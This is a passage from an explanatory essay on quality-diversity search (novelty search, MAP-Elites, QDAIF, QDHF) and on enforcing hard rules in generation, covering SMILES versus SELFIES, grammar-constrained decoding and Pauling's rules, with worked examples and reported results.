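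Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal when it chooses parents. It rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, and keeps an archive of behaviours that were very unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a new candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

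Here μᵢ is the i-th most similar behaviour. If k is 2 and the two nearest behaviours are at distances of 3 and 5, the candidate's novelty is 4. The score compares a design only with the search's own record, so it can be high even if engineers have long used that design.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the program rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, and the other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing far from where earlier robots had finished. The maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, and the real route first takes the robot away from it. The goal-based version settles on robots that stop in a dead end, because nearly every change to their route lowers their score. Novelty search rewards the first robot to reach a dead end but gives little reward to later ones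 that stop there, so the search moves on to other parts of the maze.

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, goal-seeking in 3, and random selection of parents in 4. In this maze, selecting parents by their distance to the goal therefore worked no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search and goal-seeking both solved an easier maze in every run, but goal-seeking needed about three times as many trials.

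These results depend on the maze having outer walls, which limit where a robot can end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the walls, robots could score highly for novelty by wandering off in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 solved by goal-seeking. Writing resembles the open maze, because there is no limit to the number of different meaningless texts.

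### The minimal criterion

A simple way to keep the search out of the empty field is to add a basic rule that candidates must meet. Lehman and Stanley did this in 2010 and called the rule a minimal criterion. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius explain in *Constrained Novelty Search* that a candidate that fails the criterion gets a novelty score of zero. In mazes without outer walls, this worked better than novelty search alone.

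The criterion works for hard rules but not for degrees of quality. If a joke generator's only criterion is that the output must be recognisable as a joke, a weak joke that nobody has told before will score higher than an excellent one that resembles an earlier joke.

It also gives no guidance when almost every candidate fails. If every candidate scores zero, the program chooses parents at random until it happens to produce a valid one. Lehman and Stanley suggested starting such searches with at least one example that already meets the criterion.

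### MAP-Elites

Most people who want variety also want each result to be good. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, an algorithm that many later quality-diversity methods build on. The user chooses a measure of quality and one or more descriptors, the properties in which the solutions should differ. For a robot, quality might be speed, and the descriptors might be height and weight. The user then divides each descriptor into ranges, which together form a grid of cells, such as "tall and light". The program works as follows:

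1. Generate some random solutions and put each one in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in the same cell, keep only the best.
2. Choose a stored solution at random and make an altered copy of it.
3. Measure the copy's quality and descriptors.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it is better than the solution already there, which it replaces. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time or money runs out.

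Each solution competes only with others in its own cell. A slow, heavy robot survives until the program finds a faster one of the same height and weight.

Suppose a program writes poems, a judge scores them from 1 to 10, and the grid has two tones and three forms. The program starts with a happy limerick that scores 6 and a dark sonnet that scores 7. It rewrites the sonnet and gets a dark haiku that scores 5, which it keeps because the cell for dark haikus is empty. Next it rewrites the limerick and gets another happy limerick, which it discards because it scores 5, less than the stored one. Finally, it rewrites the haiku and gets a dark sonnet that scores 9, which replaces the original sonnet.

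| | Limerick | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 6 | empty | empty |
| Dark | empty | 5 | 9 |

Researchers usually report coverage and a QD score for such a grid. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a solution, here 3 of 6, or 50%. The QD score is the sum of the stored solutions' quality scores, here 6 + 5 + 9 = 20. A grid with a dull poem scoring 4 in every cell would have full coverage and a QD score of 24, so a higher QD score does not guarantee that any single poem is better.

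The best poem in this example came from the weakest, which a program that kept only its highest-scoring poems might have thrown away. Mouret and Clune call it goal switching when a solution found for one cell is a good starting point for another. They cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches for each one.

Some cells may stay empty however long the program runs. A very tall robot below a certain weight may be physically impossible or merely hard to find, and the grid alone does not show which. Coverage below 100% therefore does not always mean the search failed.

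### Stories and poems

To use MAP-Elites for writing, a program needs a way to alter a text, judge its quality and identify its kind. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses language models for all three. Its method, QDAIF, gives a model a few stored texts and has it write another like them. QDAIF then prompts a second model with a yes-or-no question about quality, such as whether the text is a good story about a spy and a politician. The probability the model assigns to "yes" relative to "no" determines the quality score. Similar questions place each story on scales from romance to horror and from a happy ending to a tragic one.

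Bradley and colleagues tested this on short stories about a spy and a politician and on opinion pieces about eating vegetables, with 2,000 steps per run and five runs per method. QDAIF had significantly higher QD scores than all four simpler methods, including one that selected texts only for quality. The spy in the simpler methods' stories tended to act predictably, for example by stabbing the politician, while in one QDAIF story the spy turned into a monster and killed everyone.

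The model that guided QDAIF's search also supplied the scores in this comparison, which gives QDAIF an advantage. When people rated the texts, QDAIF's QD score was 0.772, almost the same as the 0.767 for the simplest method, which kept giving the model the same handwritten examples. The simplest method's texts had slightly higher average quality (4.1 out of 5, against 3.9). But people read only five texts from each selected run, chosen to spread across the range of tones or genres, so their ratings could not be used to compare how many cells each method had filled. The raters were some of the researchers and their colleagues, though they did not know which method had produced which text.

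The model was fairly good at sorting texts into categories. It chose the same category as a human rater 73% of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. When both raters agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time. Telling romance from horror is easier than judging a story's originality, which language models do poorly.

#### High scores for poor texts

The model's quality scores were less dependable. They correlated with people's ratings over most of the range, but not between 0.995 and 1. This is a serious weakness in a program that keeps the highest-scoring texts, because the longer it runs, the more of its stored texts will have scores in that top range.

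Bradley and colleagues also tried scoring texts by how close their embeddings were to the embedding of a short description. The highest-scoring texts closely resembled the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". In one matched comparison, people rated these texts 1.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts from QDAIF.

A search can also score well with the judging model but poorly with human raters. When QDAIF began with texts that the model had written without examples, its QD scores were roughly as high as when it began with handwritten ones, but the human QD score was about half as high (0.383 compared with 0.772). Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had drifted towards odd texts that the judging model rated highly. They suggest using several different models as judges, since a text that exploits one model's weakness may not score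 well with the others.

#### Asking for a dark limerick

For poetry, Bradley and colleagues used GPT-4 and a grid of 25 cells, each pairing a form (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick or hymn) with a tone (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic or reflective). At each step, GPT-4 rewrote a stored poem in a different form and tone, then identified the new poem's form and tone and rated it from 1 to 10. The highest possible QD score was therefore 250. QDAIF averaged 130 after 200 steps, compared with 76 for writing 200 poems without guidance and 99 for rewriting the same starting poem 200 times.

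QDAIF still left some cells empty, including some of those for limericks. Bradley and colleagues fixed this by naming a random form and tone in each request to rewrite a poem. But asking GPT-4 for a new poem in a random form and tone each time, without any stored poems, was much simpler and worked about as well. The search did better only with an older version of GPT-4.

This fits Mouret and Clune's point that their algorithm is unnecessary if a program can go directly to any cell. Engineers can't directly produce a robot design with a chosen energy consumption, so they have to generate designs and see which cells they fall into. A capable language model, however, can usually write a dark limerick on request. Search is therefore most useful for writing when the user wants something hard to specify in a prompt, or wants the new texts to develop from an existing one. The poems in Bradley and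 colleagues' grid, for example, kept some of the imagery of their starting poem, which mentions "fields of green waves".

Search is also more useful when a program can test quality. Lehman and colleagues (2022), whose work QDAIF extends, had a language model alter Python programs that design walking robots, with height, width and mass as the descriptors. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems for mathematical and scientific discovery, likewise use language models to revise stored programs that a checker can score.

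### Choosing descriptors

A quality-diversity search preserves only the differences that its descriptors record. Descriptors can be crude and still work, as Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments show. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, novelty search still found the way out, though it took about three times as many trials. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so a robot that had found the right corridor might not count as novel if another had already got as close in a dead end.

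Bradley and colleagues ran into a similar problem with fiction. When they used a scale from "hero spy" to "hero politician", many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters, which a writer would normally care about. A search over genre also won't cover both first-person and third-person narration unless someone makes point of view a descriptor.

Adding descriptors for everything that might matter soon becomes impractical. With ten ranges for each descriptor, two descriptors make 100 cells and five make 100,000. At one model call per attempt, filling the larger grid would take at least 100,000 calls. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) avoids descriptors. Its program evolves mazes and the agents that navigate them at the same time, subject to a minimal criterion, and a single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes. Evolving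 problems alongside solutions makes sense for mazes, but it is less obvious what problems would evolve alongside the stories in a search for short stories.

#### Learning descriptors from people

People may find it easier to recognise an interesting difference than to define it in advance. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, therefore learn the descriptors from judgments of similarity. A person sees three solutions and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The method, QDHF, then trains a small program that turns each solution into a few numbers, which become its descriptors. If the person chose the second solution, training reduces

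max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

Here D is the distance between two solutions' descriptors and m is a fixed margin. Suppose m is 0.2, the first and second solutions are 0.5 apart, and the first and third are 0.6 apart. The result is 0.1, so training adjusts the descriptors to increase the difference between these distances. Once the difference reaches 0.2, the result is zero and this judgment no longer affects training.

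The random solutions at the start of a search are often poor, and descriptors learned from them may not suit the better solutions that come later. QDHF therefore collects new judgments during the search, updates the descriptors and rearranges the grid. Ding and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm, where the true descriptor is the position of the arm's end. They simulated the human judgments by comparing these positions. When every solution found during the search was counted, QDHF had a QD score of 72.5, close to the 74.8 of a search that used the true positions. A version that learned its descriptors only once, at the start, scored 54.5.

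QDHF did less well at keeping the solutions it found. It scored 56.4 on the solutions still stored at the end, compared with 74.8 for the search that used the true positions. Its learned descriptors must have put some distinct arm positions into the same cell, which could hold only one.

Ding and colleagues also used QDHF to search for varied images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They took the judgments from DreamSim, a model trained on people's comparisons of images, because asking people during every search would have been slow. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", the learned descriptors roughly corresponded to the size of the bear and the type of landscape. A blind study of 50 evaluations compared QDHF's set of images with a baseline set, made by generating the same number of images and keeping those that best matched the prompt. Participants preferred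 QDHF's set in 58.4% of responses and the baseline in 31.9%, and were undecided in the rest. The baseline is a fair comparison for quality but a weak one for variety, because its images were chosen only for how well they matched the prompt.

Variety also helped the images match the requests. Image models often confuse the properties of two objects. For example, a request for "a brown car and a red clock" produced red cars. People judged QDHF's set more accurate for 52.8% of such requests and the ordinary set for 40.6%. If a model's most typical images all contain the same mistake, a more varied set is more likely to include a correct one.

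### Game levels that don't work yet

Design problems usually come with hard rules. A machine part must bear its load, and every player in a strategy game must be able to reach the others. MAP-Elites and the minimal criterion can both enforce such rules by discarding any design that breaks them, but a discarded design may need only a small change to become both valid and unusual. The best valid designs are also often close to breaking a rule. For example, a cheap part that is barely strong enough closely resembles some designs that are slightly too weak.

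Liapis and colleagues keep these failures but exclude them from the results. Their program maintains one population of candidates that satisfy the rules and another of candidates that don't. It rewards valid candidates for novelty and invalid ones for coming closer to satisfying the rules. Candidates breed only within their own population, but their offspring go into whichever population matches their validity. An invalid design can therefore have a valid descendant that adds variety to the valid population.

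They tested this on maps for strategy games, inspired by Sentient Sketchbook, a tool that suggests alternatives while a designer draws a map. Each map is a grid of open ground, obstacles, player bases and resources. A map is playable only if open paths connect every base to every other base and every resource. An unplayable map's score depends on how many of these paths are blocked. On the largest maps, with 256 tiles, only 10 of a million random maps were playable.

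The table compares this method with the minimal criterion, which gives unplayable maps no credit. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps after 100 generations.

| Large maps | Found a playable map, crossover | Diversity, crossover | Found a playable map, mutation | Diversity, mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion | 7 of 50 runs | 0.18 | 50 of 50 runs | 0.54 |
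| Two populations | 50 of 50 runs | 0.36 | 50 of 50 runs | 0.54 |

Keeping the unplayable maps made a great difference when the program made new maps mainly by combining two old ones. When it used only mutation, which changed 5 to 20% of a map's tiles, both methods always succeeded and ended with almost the same diversity. The two-population method still found its first playable map sooner, after about 6 generations on average, compared with 20 for the other method. But it ended with only about half as many playable maps, because it reserves part of its population for unplayable ones.

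Starting with one handmade playable map removes the difficulty of finding the first one. With crossover, the two-population method still produced more varied maps (0.36 against 0.27), so the unplayable maps helped with more than finding the first playable one. A variant that rewarded unplayable maps for novelty instead of for being nearly playable scored 0.43. But without the handmade map, this variant found a playable map in only 30 of 50 runs. With mutation alone, neither version improved on the minimal criterion.

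Whether broken designs are worth keeping therefore depends on how hard the rules are to satisfy and how the program changes the designs. The diversity measure compares maps tile by tile, which suits a tool whose users look at the maps. But two maps can differ in half their tiles and still play much the same, so a designer who wanted varied strategies would need a different measure.

### Matching words and pictures

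A design often has parts that must fit together, such as a game's description and its cover. If a program improves only the cover, the new picture may suit another description better than its own. *MAP-Elites with Transverse Assessment for Multimodal Problems in Creative Domains* (Zammit, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites to take advantage of this.

Their program invents descriptions and covers for imaginary video games. It stores the games in a grid with 16 topics for the description and 16 combinations of complexity and colourfulness for the cover. It measures quality by CLIP score, a model's estimate of how well a picture matches a text. Ordinary MAP-Elites keeps an altered cover with its original description. Transverse assessment also tries the new cover with the description of every stored game whose cover has the same combination of complexity and colourfulness. It ranks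 the pairs by CLIP score and stores the first one that fills an empty cell or scores higher than the game already there. It tests new descriptions with stored covers in the same way.

Zammit and colleagues ran both methods ten times on each of seven titles, such as "Neon Moon" and "The Princess of Thieves". Transverse assessment produced significantly better matches on average for six titles. It filled significantly fewer cells for two titles, because the program stores at most one new pair per step, and that pair often replaces a weaker one in an occupied cell. QD scores were mostly similar. On separate measures of distance between texts and between pictures, transverse assessment's results were at least as varied overall, and its texts were more varied for some titles.

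These results are stronger evidence that the covers match their descriptions better than that they are better designed. Nobody asked players or game developers what they thought of the covers, and a generic picture can get a high CLIP score if its description is also generic. For "The Shadow Warrior 2: Shadows of the Past", most of the published examples show masked fighters, often with swords in a foggy forest. One description names real game studios, which probably came from the text generator's training data.

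The comparison also gave both methods the same number of steps, but ordinary MAP-Elites scores one new pair per step, while transverse assessment can score up to 16. This hardly matters with CLIP, which is fast. If each score required a physical simulation or a person's opinion, transverse assessment could take many times as much time or money, and ordinary MAP-Elites might do better if it used those resources to run more steps.

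Generating candidates can also take a lot of computation. Zammit and colleagues wrote their descriptions with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, because it was fast enough to run thousands of times. The text was poor, with grammatical errors and sentences that trail off. A newer model would have written better descriptions, but it would have used more computation on each one the search discarded.

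## When enforcing every rule made the output worse

Designers can make a program's output obey a hard rule in two ways. They can let the program generate freely and discard whatever breaks the rule, or they can make it unable to break the rule. The second way avoids wasted output, but in a well-studied case from chemistry it made the results worse. Language models that have to write in a strict format can have much the same problem.

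### Two ways to write a molecule

Many molecule generators are language models that write molecules as text, usually in a notation called SMILES. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses mark branches, an equals sign marks a double bond, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. The notation usually omits hydrogen atoms because software can work out where they go. Ethanol is CCO, and cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, is C1CCCCC1. Some strings don't describe a possible molecule. C1CCCCC opens a ring and never closes it, and C(C)(C)(C)(C)C gives one carbon five bonds.

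A newer notation, SELFIES, rules out both errors. Its software turns any sequence of SELFIES symbols into a possible molecule by reinterpreting the symbols that would break a rule. For example, if a symbol specifies a double bond to an atom that has room for only one more bond, the software makes a single bond instead.

In *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, Skinnider (2024) trained models on the same molecules written as either SMILES or SELFIES strings. The main experiments used random samples of 100,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database, and each model generated 500,000 strings. All the SELFIES strings were valid, compared with an average of 90.2% of the SMILES strings. But after Skinnider discarded the invalid strings, the new molecules from the SMILES models matched the training molecules better than those from the SELFIES models did.

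The main measure of this match was the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which compares two sets of molecules by the average and spread of a neural network's responses to their chemical and biological properties. A lower distance means a closer match. Skinnider left out molecules copied from the training set, so a model could not score well by repeating them. The SMILES models also did better with larger and smaller training sets, a different database and a different type of neural network. Novelty relative to the training set did not distinguish the two notations, since it was above 99% for both unless the training molecules were unusually alike.

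### Switching the rule off

The SMILES models' advantage was greatest where they produced the most invalid strings. Skinnider suspected that invalid strings were low-confidence samples, and found that the models had given them lower probabilities than valid ones. This was partly because invalid strings tend to be longer, but the difference remained in the average probability per symbol. Discarding invalid strings therefore also removes many of a model's poorest samples.

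That is only a correlation, and SMILES and SELFIES differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of the rule, Skinnider took strings that the SELFIES models had generated and changed how the software decoded them. One version allowed carbon to form five bonds, and another removed all limits on bonds. Skinnider then discarded the impossible molecules. Allowing five bonds improved the match to the training set, and removing all limits improved it further. The strings were the same each time, so the improvement must have come from discarding the faulty ones instead of repairing them.

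The repairs had changed the kinds of rings in the molecules. Strings that needed a repair produced too few aromatic rings, such as benzene, and too many non-aromatic ones, such as cyclohexane. This is likely because SELFIES writes benzene with alternating single and double bonds, and changing one of the double bonds to a single bond makes the ring non-aromatic.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 strings, of which 900 are valid and 630 of those contain an aromatic ring. The other 100 are invalid, and only 20 of them would contain an aromatic ring after repair. If the software discards the invalid strings, 70% of the remaining molecules have an aromatic ring. If it repairs them, the figure falls to 65%. Each repaired molecule is chemically possible, but the collection as a whole is less like what the model learned.

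For chemists who want molecules unlike those in the training set, Skinnider's next test is more relevant. It measured how much unseen chemistry the models reached. GDB-13 is a database of all the roughly 975 million drug-like molecules with up to 13 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Skinnider trained models on 100,000 of them and had each model generate 100 million strings. The SELFIES models produced more valid molecules, but the SMILES models found significantly more of the molecules in the database. Many of the SELFIES models' valid molecules fell outside it, and a standard novelty score would have counted those as successes.

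SMILES has biases too. *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* reports that models trained on SMILES have trouble producing molecules with many rings, whose strings are longer and contain more digits to match. Discarding invalid strings cannot correct this, and may make it worse if the strings for these molecules are invalid more often. Removing the limits on bonds narrowed the gap between the notations, but the SELFIES models generally still did worse than the SMILES models, for reasons that Skinnider leaves to future work.

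### One model, both notations

Larger models have since shown that the better notation depends on the task. *BioMatrix* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of molecules and proteins that can write in either notation. The table shows results for its larger version, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Task | SMILES | SELFIES |
|---|---|---|
| Write any drug-like molecule (share valid) | 98.3% | 99.8% |
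| Make a given molecule more drug-like | 81% | 93% |
| Write a molecule with given numbers of atoms | 27.7% | 2.6% |
| Write a molecule with given numbers of bonds | 11.0% | 0.6% |
| Write a molecule with given chemical groups | 27.1% | 0.5% |

SELFIES nearly failed at the last three tasks, in which any valid molecule that met the specification would have counted. Pei and colleagues explain that the meaning of a SELFIES symbol depends on what comes before it. In one of their examples, a string with six carbon symbols decodes to pentane, which has five carbons, because the symbol after a branch marker gives the length of the branch and adds no atom, so a model can't get six carbons just by writing six carbon symbols. Chemical groups are also harder to recognise. A benzene ring in SMILES is typically the string c1ccccc1, but SELFIES may split it into separate pieces, depending on the rest of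 the molecule.

The flexible decoding guarantees a valid molecule but makes it harder to control which molecule comes out. A user who asks for a particular chemical group may get a valid molecule that lacks it, which is no use to them.

SELFIES did better when the model had to improve a molecule's drug-likeness, but nearly all of its lead came from producing more valid answers. With SMILES, 87% of the answers were valid and 81% succeeded, so about 93% of the valid answers were successes. With SELFIES, 99% were valid and 93% succeeded, so the share was about 94%. Discarding the invalid SMILES answers and trying again would have almost eliminated the difference.

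These results do not contradict Skinnider's. When Pei and colleagues had the model write molecules freely, they measured validity, uniqueness, novelty and diversity, but not how well the molecules matched the training data.

### When repair is worthwhile

Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* that repairing invalid strings can work well. They let the model write in SMILES and repaired only the strings that failed. Their program, SmiSelf, skips errors such as a surplus bracket, converts the result to SELFIES, whose decoding rules correct any impossible bonds, and converts it back to SMILES.

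In one test, GPT-3.5 received a few examples of acrylates, a family of compounds used to make plastics, and generated 100 more. Only 23 were valid, and 19 of those were acrylates. After repair, all 100 were valid and 83 were acrylates.

Repair greatly increased the number of valid molecules but not the share that were acrylates. Before repair, 19 of the 23 valid molecules were acrylates, which is also 83%. The repaired molecules were therefore about as likely to be acrylates as those that were valid from the start, which suggests that most of the errors were in spelling and that the model was already generating the right kind of molecule. Discarding the failures instead would have required about 440 attempts to collect 83 acrylates, more than 300 additional calls to the model.

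In another test, GPT-4 wrote molecules to match written descriptions. Repair raised validity from 89.9% to 100%, while the average similarity to the correct molecule fell slightly, from 0.739 to 0.718 on one scale. Part of this fall occurred because the average excludes invalid answers, so it included the hardest cases only after repair. The Fréchet distance improved from 0.41 to 0.31, the opposite of what Skinnider found. This may be because the tasks differ. Each description has one correct molecule, so discarding a failed answer leaves the set one molecule short, whereas Skinnider's models could write another string to replace a discarded one.

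When GPT-4 wrote in SELFIES from the start, 100% of its outputs were also valid, but only 17.9% exactly matched the correct molecule, compared with 28.0% for SMILES. Tao and colleagues think one reason is that language models have seen much more SMILES in training.

In *ChemFixer*, Park, Song and Lee (2025) trained a separate model to make the repairs, using invalid strings paired with the molecules they should have represented. The model corrected between 46% and 72% of the invalid strings from six generators. Park and colleagues argue that this recovers promising molecules that the generators would otherwise lose. For all six generators, though, the repaired molecules were further from real ones than the ordinary valid molecules from the same generator were, with Fréchet distances 5 to 12% higher. The direction agrees with Skinnider's finding, but the loss is small enough that a chemist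 with few candidates might accept it.

### The same fault in text

Software often needs a language model to reply in a strict format, such as a database query or a record in JSON, a common data format. Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees the format by using a program to rule out, before the model chooses each token, every token that could not lead to a valid result. But the program checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one.

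Suppose a bookshop's AI assistant must reply with the exact title of a book in stock, and a customer has described *Dune*. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.9 as the first word, mostly because it is likely to write a sentence such as "The book you want is Dune". After "The", it has only a 1% chance of completing a title in stock. The other 0.1 goes to "Dune", which is always a valid reply. Both words can begin a title, so masking rules out neither.

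| First word | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Share with masking | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| Dune | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 92% |

The correct share of replies beginning with "The" is the share among valid replies when the model writes freely. Valid replies that begin with "The" have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and "Dune" has 0.1, so the correct share is 0.009/0.109, or about 8%. With masking, the model starts with "The" 90% of the time and must then complete a title that begins with that word, which it would do only 1% of the time after "The" if it wrote freely.

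*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the general formula. If h is the probability that the model will finish validly from a given point, the correct probability of the next token v is

p(v | text so far) · h(text so far + v) / h(text so far)

Masking leaves out h, except that it excludes tokens for which h is zero.

Leaving out h can also reduce diversity. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five binary digits at random, under a rule that a string starting with 0 must be 00000. One valid string starts with 0 and 16 start with 1, so each of these 17 strings should appear 1/17 of the time. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time and can then only add more zeros, so half of its output is 00000.

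As with SELFIES, outputs that would have failed become valid outputs that the model did not favour. Discarding failures avoids this fault because it leaves the relative probabilities of the valid outputs unchanged.

#### Correcting the mask

Discarding invalid outputs is slow when valid ones are rare. A method called ASAp speeds it up by recording each failure and lowering the probability of the choices that led to it. But *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to approach the right distribution. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most failures. If there are very many possible errors, it has to encounter each one separately.

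Özgü and colleagues estimate h in advance. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model, record which are valid, and train a small program to predict validity from the current position in the grammar and the next token. During generation, the program multiplies the probability of each permitted token by its estimate. On average, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times lower than with masking alone. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, compared with up to 20 times as long for ASAp.

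*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with reinforcement learning while the mask is on. It rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn which opening tokens lead to good results.

#### How much harm masking does

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that masking does no harm when the prompt and the expected format stay the same, and that it improved results by up to 17.4%. The bookshop example shows how this can be true despite the distortion. Masking never lowers the probability of any valid reply, because it only redistributes the probability that would have gone to invalid ones. The assistant replies "Dune" 10% of the time with or without masking, but would do so 92% of the time if it could discard invalid replies and try again. Masking is therefore at least as good as a single unmasked attempt, but can be much worse than repeated attempts.

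In everyday use the distortion is often small, because developers also ask for the format in the prompt. If the model would write valid JSON anyway, h is close to 1 for every likely token and the mask changes little. Asking for the format may do more damage than enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a significant effect on accuracy in 39. In 36 of these, the effect was already present when the prompt asked for the format without enforcing it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that very small models are especially at risk of giving a wrong answer in a valid format, because keeping to the format takes up more of their limited capacity.

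Asking for some formats also makes answers more alike. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated a version of the one-word census with 44 models and 31 requests, changing only the reply format, to JSON. When the models had to pick any word, the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Enforcing the format with a mask made almost no further difference. XML, which models also often use to communicate with software, had a similar effect across the whole census, but two other data formats had no reliable effect. Putting the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh therefore suspects that much of the narrowing comes from training models to use software tools.

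A developer who wants varied ideas in JSON might do better to ask for them in ordinary prose and convert them afterwards.

### A rule that most real crystals break

Carbon's four bonds and the grammar of JSON are hard rules, so the only question is how to apply them. Enforcing a rule does more harm when the rule is a convention. In 1929, the chemist Linus Pauling published five rules about how atoms arrange themselves in ionic crystals, such as metal oxides. Chemists still teach and use these rules, and someone designing a generator of new materials might well want to build them in.

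George, Waroquiers and colleagues (2020), in *The Limited Predictive Power of the Pauling Rules*, checked the rules against about 5,000 known oxides. Only 13% satisfied the second to fifth rules together. (They left the first rule out of this total because the result depends heavily on which estimates of atomic size one uses. Tested alone, it correctly predicted 66% of the arrangements around metal atoms.)

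The rules differ in how often they fail. The second requires the charges around each oxygen atom to balance, and only about 20% of oxygen atoms came very close to this. Each metal atom sits in a cage of oxygen atoms, and the fourth rule is that the cages around metals with a high charge and few neighbours tend not to touch. About 40% of the structures tested were exceptions, including barium titanate, which has a very common crystal structure. The fifth is that atoms of the same kind tend to have the same surroundings throughout a crystal, and this was true of about 70% of the oxides.

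A generator that enforced the last four of Pauling's rules could never produce 87% of the oxides in the test, all of which exist. Generating freely and filtering afterwards would not help, because the filter would reject the same crystals. Pauling's wording was less strict than a filter would be, since several of the rules describe only what "tends" to happen.

The rules may still be useful for choosing which candidates to examine first. George and colleagues tested only known oxides, so their result does not show how many unstable structures the rules would exclude. If the rules excluded nearly all of them, a candidate that complied would be more likely to be stable than one that didn't.

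Even a better rule may not be safe to enforce. *Understanding and rationalizing the structure of ionic solids* tested a more recent one, Beck's extended coordination number rule, on 1,038 compounds. The rule completely matched the real structure in 59.9% of cases, and another 22.3% deviated from it in ways that could be explained. A generator that strictly enforced the rule would exclude about 40% of the compounds, including those with explainable deviations.

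### Filtering or building the rule in

When a rule must never be broken, the choice depends largely on how many attempts it takes to get a valid output and the resources each attempt uses. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the share of outputs that are valid.

| Case | Share valid | Attempts per valid output |
|---|---|---|
| Skinnider's SMILES models | 90.2% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 writing acrylates | 23% | 4.3 |
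| Bookshop assistant | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| Random large maps in the strategy-game study | 0.001% | 100,000 |

Filtering is the obvious choice for Skinnider's models. Checking a million SMILES strings takes about seven and a half minutes on one processor, and the models need only about 11% more attempts to replace the failures. Filtering also suits any project that needs a large and varied collection, because a distortion too small to notice in one molecule can affect the whole set. But it does not work for the random maps. There, a program has to build in some of the rule or, as Liapis and colleagues did, keep the failures and improve them.

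In intermediate cases, whether repair helps depends on why outputs fail. If most failures are spelling errors, as they seem to have been for the acrylates, repair recovers the output the model nearly produced, but if the model's predictions about the content were uncertain, the repaired output is valid but arbitrary. A developer can check by comparing repaired outputs with ones that were valid from the start, as Park and colleagues did, and discard the repaired ones if they are clearly worse.

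Building the rule in makes more sense when a program needs a valid answer, such as a database query, on the first attempt. A correction like the one by Özgü and colleagues then reduces the distortion with little downside. Changing the notation can also help if it only prevents slips. *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* tested DeepSMILES, a variant of SMILES with simpler rules for brackets and rings. Validity rose from 43.5% to 54.2%, and the valid outputs were almost exactly as close to the correct fragment as with SMILES.

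Some systems enforce the rule by adjusting the whole output instead of one token at a time. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which starts with a completely scrambled sequence and refines all of it over many steps. After a refinement, the program searches for the smallest change to the model's probabilities (measured by KL divergence) that makes the sequence satisfy the rule. The model then continues refining, so it can adapt the rest of the molecule to the change, whereas SELFIES makes its repairs after the model has finished writing. In tests with limits on molecules' properties, no output broke the limits, and the method produced up to three times as many new, compliant molecules as the alternatives.

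## Scientific discovery with and without a reliable checker

Discarding bad outputs works only if a program or a person can recognise them, and in science, whether they can depends on the field. A computer can fully check a formal proof but cannot yet confirm that a research proposal is worth a year's work. The table compares the tests available for four kinds of discovery.

| Output | Usual test | What a pass leaves open |
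|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker examines every step | Whether the theorem is the intended one, and why it is true |
| Program | A computer runs the program and scores the result | Whether the score measures the real goal |
| Crystal | Software estimates its energy | Whether anyone can make it, and whether it is already known |
| Research idea | Experts read the proposal | Whether the idea works |

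### Proofs

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Such proofs have so many steps that a computer usually does the checking. In Lean, the most widely discussed system of this kind, a small program called the kernel tests each step against a fixed set of rules, regardless of how the proof was found.

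Lean's kernel checks proofs without measuring how familiar an argument looks, so a proof that no mathematician would have thought of passes as easily as one from a textbook. Enforcing Lean's rules strictly therefore doesn't reduce novelty. By contrast, a filter based on Pauling's rules would reject most real oxides, and a model judge may favour text that it can easily predict.

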